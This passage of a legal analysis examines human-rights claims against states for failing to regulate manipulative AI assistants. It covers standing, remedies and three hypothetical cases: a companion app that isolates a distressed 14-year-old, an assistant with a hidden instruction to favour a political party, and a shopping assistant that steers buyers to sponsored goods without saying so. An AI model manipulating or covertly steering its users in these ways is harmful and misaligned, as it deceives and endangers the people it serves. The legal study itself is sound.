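Most of the companies that build the leading assistants are American or Chinese, so a European duty would achieve little if the resulting rules applied only to European companies. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act covers anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are established. Developers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there for their general-purpose models, with an exception for some open models. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the new product liability rules let an injured person sue the importer or the representative.

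Collecting a fine is harder. The Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview replied that it had no place of business in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable. A large developer with European customers, offices and bank accounts can't easily make that argument, but the operator of a small companion app abroad can, and a state may then have to work through app stores and payment companies.

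Under the Convention, a state must protect people within its jurisdiction, and the user at home in Lyon is within France's jurisdiction whether the developer is in Paris or San Francisco. The developer's location affects what France can reasonably do, and so how much the European Court will expect of it. The judges would have to allow for a small country outside the EU having much less influence over an American company than the European Commission has. Such a country could still copy the EU's rules and ask companies to give its residents the protection they already give people in neighbouring EU countries.

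A claim is less promising when the user lives outside the state responsible for regulating the company. Suppose a French company's chatbot manipulates a user in Morocco. In Duarte Agostinho v. Portugal and 32 Others (2024), young people in Portugal complained about other countries' greenhouse gas emissions, and the European Court of Human Rights held that those countries had no jurisdiction over them. The user in Morocco could cite Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom (2023), in which the Court let two people living abroad complain about British surveillance because the interference with their messages took place in Britain. But British officials carried out that surveillance themselves, whereas the user would be complaining that France had failed to control a company, which looks much more like Duarte Agostinho.

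## Bringing the case: standing, remedies and three worked examples

Even a user who lives in the right country may be unable to get a court to hear her case. Article 34 of the Convention lets people complain to the European Court only if they claim to be victims of a violation, so the state's act or failure must have affected them personally and directly. The Court rejects complaints brought purely in the public interest, which lawyers call an *actio popularis*. This is a serious obstacle for the voter whose assistant has a hidden instruction, because any failure by the state to protect her would also affect millions of others.

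### Victims of a harm that reaches everyone

Climate change has forced judges to decide who is a victim when almost everybody is affected. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights worried that too broad a definition would let anyone use the courts to change government policy, while too narrow a one would leave people harmed by obvious government failures with nowhere to complain. It set a test for individuals that it called especially high. The harm must affect the applicant with high intensity, and she must have a pressing need for individual protection because no adequate measures exist to reduce it. The four women who applied in their own names did not meet this test.

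Columbia Law School's *The ECtHR's Climate Jurisprudence in 2025* (2026) reports that no individual has passed the test since. The judges repeatedly noted that applicants had sent no medical certificates, or certificates that did not connect their illness to the complaint. The ECHR Blog (2025) explains that in a Norwegian case, young people who complained of climate anxiety had no individual diagnosis. A man who blames a companion app for his depression should therefore get a dated diagnosis before he sues. In Engels v. Germany, the judges also asked whether "reasonable measures of personal adaptation" could have helped the applicants. A government would argue that closing an app is such a measure. That is a fair argument against the lonely man, but the voter can't adapt to an instruction she doesn't know about.

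*Climate change litigation and the boundaries of victim Status in ECHR law* argues that the 2024 test for victim status in effect prevents individuals from bringing climate cases. The next applicant to face the test is Mr Müllner, an Austrian whose multiple sclerosis gets worse in the heat. His case was still undecided when Verfassungsblog published *Key Implications of the Next ECHR Climate Case, Müllner v. Austria* in June 2026.

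The judges in KlimaSeniorinnen reserved the strict test for complaints that a state failed to prevent harm to an indefinite number of people. Someone who has already suffered a specific loss or injury, such as a child hurt by an app, can rely on the ordinary rules.

The judges have also been more generous to applicants in local pollution cases. *Individual vs. representative applications or environment vs. climate issues* (Sefkow-Werner, 2025) discusses Cannavacciuolo v. Italy, a 2025 judgment on decades of illegal waste dumping in Campania. The applicants had cancer or had lost relatives to it. They did not have to prove that the waste had caused any particular illness, because they had lived for years in municipalities the government had listed as affected. People from just outside the listed area lost, although the list was known to be incomplete.

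A list could matter as much in a case about AI. If a regulator published the names of assistants with undisclosed political instructions, a user could prove her exposure with her account records. A user of an assistant that nobody had inspected would have no evidence to give the court. But the Italian applicants faced a risk to their lives, and judges may require stronger proof when the harm is a shift in someone's opinion.

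### When an association can sue instead

The Swiss women's association won the case that its members could not win alone. The judges allow an association to bring a climate complaint if it meets three conditions:

- it is lawfully established in the country concerned, or has standing to act there;
- its statutes give it the purpose of defending the human rights of its members or of other affected people;
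- it is genuinely qualified and representative enough to act for them.

An association does not have to show that any of its members would count as a victim. The judges also found that Switzerland had breached the right of access to a court, because its courts had never seriously examined the association's claim.

A digital rights group would want the same standing as climate associations, but Cannavacciuolo is discouraging. Five local associations applied alongside the residents, and the judges refused to hear them because the case was "plainly not concerned with the issue of climate change" and the residents could apply for themselves. Judge Serghides thought the climate rules should apply to pollution so widespread and long-lasting. Judge Krenc agreed with the refusal but asked for consistent guidelines instead of case-by-case exceptions.

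The judges justified the climate rule partly by the interests of future generations and the risk of irreversible damage, neither of which fits a chatbot's effect on opinions very well. They also mentioned the complexity and cost of such cases, which does fit. The group's best argument is that its members can't apply for themselves because they don't know that anyone has steered them. In the Câmpeanu case (2014), the judges made an exception for someone who could not complain, letting a charity act for a severely disabled man who had died in a Romanian psychiatric hospital and had no known relatives. That exception might help a child in state care, but it would be hard to extend to millions of healthy adults.

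### The analogy with secret surveillance

Like the voter, people under secret surveillance can't prove what was hidden from them. The European Court of Human Rights' *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (2016) concerned two staff members of a group that criticised the government. Hungarian law let an anti-terrorism unit, with a minister's permission, secretly search homes and read people's messages. The two could not show that anyone had spied on them, but the judges accepted them as victims.

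The judgment, reproduced on the legal database BAILII, relies on a principle from 1978, when the judges found it unacceptable that people could lose a right "by the simple fact that the person concerned is kept unaware" of the violation. The judges now consider whether the law could affect the applicant, either because she belongs to a group it targets or because it covers every user of a service. They also consider whether national law gives her a way to check, and are more willing to hear her case if it doesn't.

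Both points favour the voter, because the assistant's instruction reaches every user and no authority will tell her what it contains. But in the Hungarian case the state had created the secret power, and the judges treated the law itself as an interference by a public authority, whereas here the secret belongs to a company. She could reduce this difference by complaining about a law that the state did make, such as a trade secrets rule that lets the company refuse every request to see its instructions. No known judgment has extended the surveillance cases this way.

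### Going through the national courts

Applicants must first use the remedies available in their own country and then apply to the Strasbourg court within four months of the final decision. The limit used to be six months, and nine of the Italian applicants missed that deadline. The MPs in Bradshaw applied almost six months after their last defeat in the British courts, which would now be too late.

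The applicant must have raised the substance of her complaint in her own country first, though not every detail. Hungary objected that Szabó and Vissy had challenged only parts of the surveillance system before its Constitutional Court. The Strasbourg court held that it was enough to have put the essence of their complaint to the Constitutional Court. Applicants need not try a remedy that has no prospect of working, so the Italian residents could go to Strasbourg without first winning or losing a case in Italy.

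In the United Kingdom, a claim that Parliament should have passed a law fails almost immediately. Section 6 of the *Human Rights Act 1998* makes it unlawful for public authorities to breach Convention rights, including by failing to act. But section 6(6) excludes a failure to put a proposal for legislation before Parliament or to make primary legislation. A claimant can still sue a regulator for not using its powers if she would count as a victim before the European Court of Human Rights, but she must generally do so within a year.

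She can also ask a higher court to declare an existing provision incompatible with her rights. Because she needs a provision to challenge, this works better against an absolute trade secrets rule than against a gap in the law. The declaration doesn't change the law or bind the parties. Liberty's *How the Human Rights Act works* explains that a minister may then amend the law by a remedial order, normally after a draft has been before Parliament for 60 days. In Burden v. the United Kingdom (2008), the European Court held that applicants need not seek a declaration before applying to it, because a declaration leaves any change to ministers.

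Germany is more open. Anyone can file a constitutional complaint free of charge, claiming that public authorities, including parliament, have violated her basic rights. The violation must affect her personally, presently and directly, and she must normally try the other courts first. She has one month after a final court decision, or one year after a law takes effect. No deadline applies while parliament fails to act at all, but the one-year limit generally applies to complaints that an existing law is too weak. Only one or two complaints in a hundred succeed.

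On standing, the German climate decision of 2021 was almost the reverse of the Swiss case in Strasbourg. The constitutional judges heard the individuals' complaints, reasoning that a person's own rights can be affected even if everyone else's are too, but rejected those of the two environmental associations. The voter should therefore complain in her own name in Germany and, if she loses, consider having an association apply to Strasbourg. The association should start its own proceedings in the German courts early, or it will face the objection that it did not try them first.

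### What a judgment obliges a state to do

The European Court can declare that a state has breached the Convention, but it cannot strike down a law or give orders to a company. After a finding of breach, the state must pay any compensation, end the violation and repair its effects as far as possible. It chooses how to do so under the supervision of the Committee of Ministers. In KlimaSeniorinnen, the judges said they could not be detailed or prescriptive about what Switzerland should do. The association did not ask for damages, but it claimed more than 500,000 Swiss francs in legal costs and received €80,000.

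The judges sometimes go further, as in Cannavacciuolo, where they gave Italy two years to draw up a strategy for the polluted area, with independent monitoring and a public information platform. But they held in Fliegenschnee v. Austria (2025) that Article 8 gives nobody a right to one particular measure. The applicants in that case wanted a ban on selling fossil fuels under Austria's Trade Act. Strasbourg Observers (2026) points out that they had filed before KlimaSeniorinnen and so had no chance to argue under its test. They would probably have lost anyway, because they were asking for a particular measure. A person who demands a ban on companion apps would get the same answer.

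A demand that the state assess a danger properly is more likely to succeed. In Greenpeace Nordic v. Norway (2025), the judges held that a state must use the best available science to assess the harm from an oil project before it authorises drilling. States don't license chatbots, so the precedent fits best when a ministry buys a chatbot for schools.

Winning a case may also change little. In Szabó and Vissy, the judges held that finding a violation was enough redress for the applicants' distress. Daily News Hungary's *Severe problems found in Hungary concerning secret surveillance* reports that in March 2023, almost seven years after the judgment became final, the Committee of Ministers expressed its "deepest concern" that Hungary had still not carried it out.

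### A 14-year-old and a regulator that had been warned

Imagine a girl of 14 who talks to a companion app most nights. Whenever she writes that she feels worthless, the app tells her that her friends will let her down and that she should stay with it. In January a children's charity sends the regulator forty transcripts of similar chats with other users. In March the girl's mother sends it her daughter's chats, in which the girl writes about hurting herself. The regulator has the power to make the company change the app, but only opens a file. In September the girl harms herself so badly that she spends two weeks in hospital.

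Her lawyer should lead with Article 8. Although she survived, the right to life is a possible second ground if her injuries were life-threatening or the activity put her life at real and imminent risk. The manipulation is easy to define as a reply that is triggered by a child's distress and turns her away from other people. The company's logs would show how often she received such replies. She doesn't need statistics on how common such harm is, because she has her hospital records and chats.

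The charity's transcripts support a regulatory duty, and the mother's email, which names a child in danger, points to the operational duty from Osman. An order to the company in April would have had a real prospect of reducing the harm. It would also have raised little difficulty over freedom of expression, since it would have targeted a technique used on children rather than any opinion.

Standing is simple too, because the girl has already suffered a specific injury and her mother can sue on her behalf. In Britain, section 6(6) would not stop them, because their complaint is about a regulator, not Parliament. The government would probably argue that they should have sued the company first, so a careful lawyer would sue both at once.

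She would probably win, perhaps in the national courts. Any award in Strasbourg would be modest. Finland had to pay the boy in K.U. €3,000, and Ireland had to pay the former pupil in O'Keeffe €30,000.

The weakest part of her case is what the regulator knew about her. Without her mother's email, the case rests on forty chats with other children, and the government can answer that it was already consulting on new rules. If the regulator had no power over companion apps, her complaint would be about a gap in the law. A British court would then reject it under section 6(6), and she would have to go to Strasbourg.

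### An assistant that favours one party

Suppose that for the eight weeks before a parliamentary election, a popular assistant has a hidden instruction to work in points that favour one party. The company's owner supports that party, and no foreign state is involved. The party narrowly wins or loses the popular vote, and a former employee then publishes the instruction.

How many votes could it have moved? The following inputs are invented, apart from the effect:

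- 10 million people vote.
- 3 million of them use the assistant.
- Half of those users, 1.5 million people, use it regularly during the eight weeks.
- Without the steering, the rival party would win by 100,000 votes.
- The steering moves opinion by 1 percentage point, the best estimate for covert argument in the experiment by Velez and colleagues.

If everyone who changes sides moves from the rival to the favoured party, each switch narrows the gap by two votes. The gap shrinks by 2 × 1,500,000 × 0.01, or 30,000 votes, and the rival still wins by 70,000. A tie would require an effect of about 3.3 points. The 1-point figure is an average that already includes users who never encountered the covert argument, so reducing it again for them would be a mistake.

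| Effect on exposed voters | Origin of the figure | Voters who switch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.6 points | Low end of the margin of error for covert argument | 24,000, towards the rival | Rival wins by 148,000 |
| 1 point | Best estimate for covert argument | 15,000 | Rival wins by 70,000 |
| 3.7 points | High end of the margin of error | 55,500 | Favoured party wins by 11,000 |
| 21 points | One openly persuasive conversation | 315,000 | Favoured party wins by 530,000 |

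So the same experiment is consistent with a steering effort that backfires and with one that decides the election. The last row does little to help the voter, because it measures open argument, which a disclosure rule would not stop.

All these figures count a changed opinion as a changed vote, which favours her case. The experiment asked people about basic income, and many people who change their minds about a policy keep voting for the same party. If one in three switches parties, even the 3.7-point effect leaves the rival 63,000 votes ahead. Persuasion also fades. Suppose a conversation with a 21-point effect took place a month before the vote and 40 per cent of that effect lasted, as for one model in the 2025 experiments. If one in three of those still persuaded switched parties, the effect would be 2.8 points and the rival would win by 16,000 votes.

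The survey figures could also understate an assistant's effect on the vote. In the petition experiments, AI mostly got people who already sympathised to act, so an assistant might bring a party's own supporters to the polls without changing anyone's opinion. Each extra supporter would move the gap by only one vote, but the survey figures would not include that vote.

National totals also don't show the effect in individual seats. In a constituency with 50,000 voters and the same rate of use, 7,500 would have been exposed. A 1-point effect would change the gap between the two parties by 150 votes, enough to decide a very close seat.

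A voter or a losing candidate would rely on the right to free elections. The wrong is easy to prove, since the instruction names a party and the company kept it secret. Freedom of expression would not block a narrow rule requiring notice of any standing political instruction, which is what the claim calls for. In the EU, the regulation on political advertising may already require a label, because a vote was pending. That would strengthen a claim against the company but weaken one against the state, which could reply that it had legislated.

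The claim would probably fail in Strasbourg. The judges might follow the surveillance cases and treat her as a victim, or they could leave that question open, as they did in Bradshaw. But they would have to extend Bradshaw to a domestic company, and she would still have to meet its "very essence" threshold. The threshold is the weakest part of her case, because an effect that may be zero is poor evidence that she meets it. Pentney also criticises the Bradshaw judges for neglecting the "public" aspect of the right to free elections. If the test gave more weight to that aspect, the judges might consider whether the campaign was fair to everyone, which would suit this case far better.

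Her chances would improve if the employee had warned the election authority before polling day and been ignored. In Britain, a losing candidate could also petition the Election Court, but generally only within 21 days of the result. If the instruction became public a month later, it would be too late to petition.

### A shopping assistant that prefers dearer goods

A woman asks a shopping assistant for a reliable washing machine. It recommends one at €649 and describes a similar model at €499 as "basic". She buys the €649 machine. Its manufacturer pays the company behind the assistant a commission, which the assistant never mentions.

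This case has the best evidence. In an experiment by Salvi and colleagues, hidden promotion nearly doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. The manipulation is also easy to define, because EU consumer law already bans undisclosed paid placement in search results. That ban probably covers a chatbot's answer to a shopping question. Requiring sellers to disclose payments raises few free-expression problems.

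Her claim against the state would almost certainly fail at the outset, mainly because she has no suitable right to invoke. Overpaying by €150 is not serious enough to engage the right to private life under Article 8. A choice between washing machines is not a conviction under Article 9. The Convention's protection of property helps her little because she paid willingly. The European Court can also reject a complaint if the applicant has suffered no significant disadvantage, as it did in Ionescu v. Romania (2010) over an alleged loss of €90. In the EU, she would also be complaining about a state that has already passed the law she wants.

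She should sue the company or, better, tell a consumer organisation. Under the EU's Representative Actions Directive, approved organisations can seek injunctions and compensation for groups of consumers, so they don't face the bar that stopped the Italian associations. A single shopper would narrowly fail on proof, but a group claim may ease that problem. Suppose that 100,000 people bought the more expensive machine and that the steering caused 45 per cent of those purchases, the share estimated in the bookshop experiment. About 45,000 buyers would have lost €150 each, or €6.75 million in total. Some national courts would accept such an estimate, but others would require proof for each buyer.

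The result would change if the assistant steered people in debt towards expensive loans and a regulator ignored the complaints. A borrower who lost her home could then rely on Article 8, which protects the home as well as private life.

### How these claims fail

A lawyer can use the following list before filing. Any one of these faults can be enough to lose the case.

- The claimant chooses a right that does not cover the harm. The shopper has no human right to a cheaper washing machine, and a voter who relies on Article 9 alone may fail because her opinion is not a settled conviction.
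- The claim never defines the manipulation. "The app was manipulative" gives a judge nothing to test, whereas "the app answered a child's distress by running down her friends" does.
- Nobody can trace the harm to a person. Missing medical certificates, deleted chats and average effects close to zero all lead here, so a claimant should ask the company to preserve its logs as soon as she suspects something.
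- The state has already legislated. The claimant must then show that the law is seriously inadequate or that nobody enforces it, and she should expect a government to pass new rules while her case is waiting.
- The remedy would censor. A court may agree that the steering was wrong and still refuse if the claimant asks it to block an assistant, or to make officials decide which political answers are balanced.
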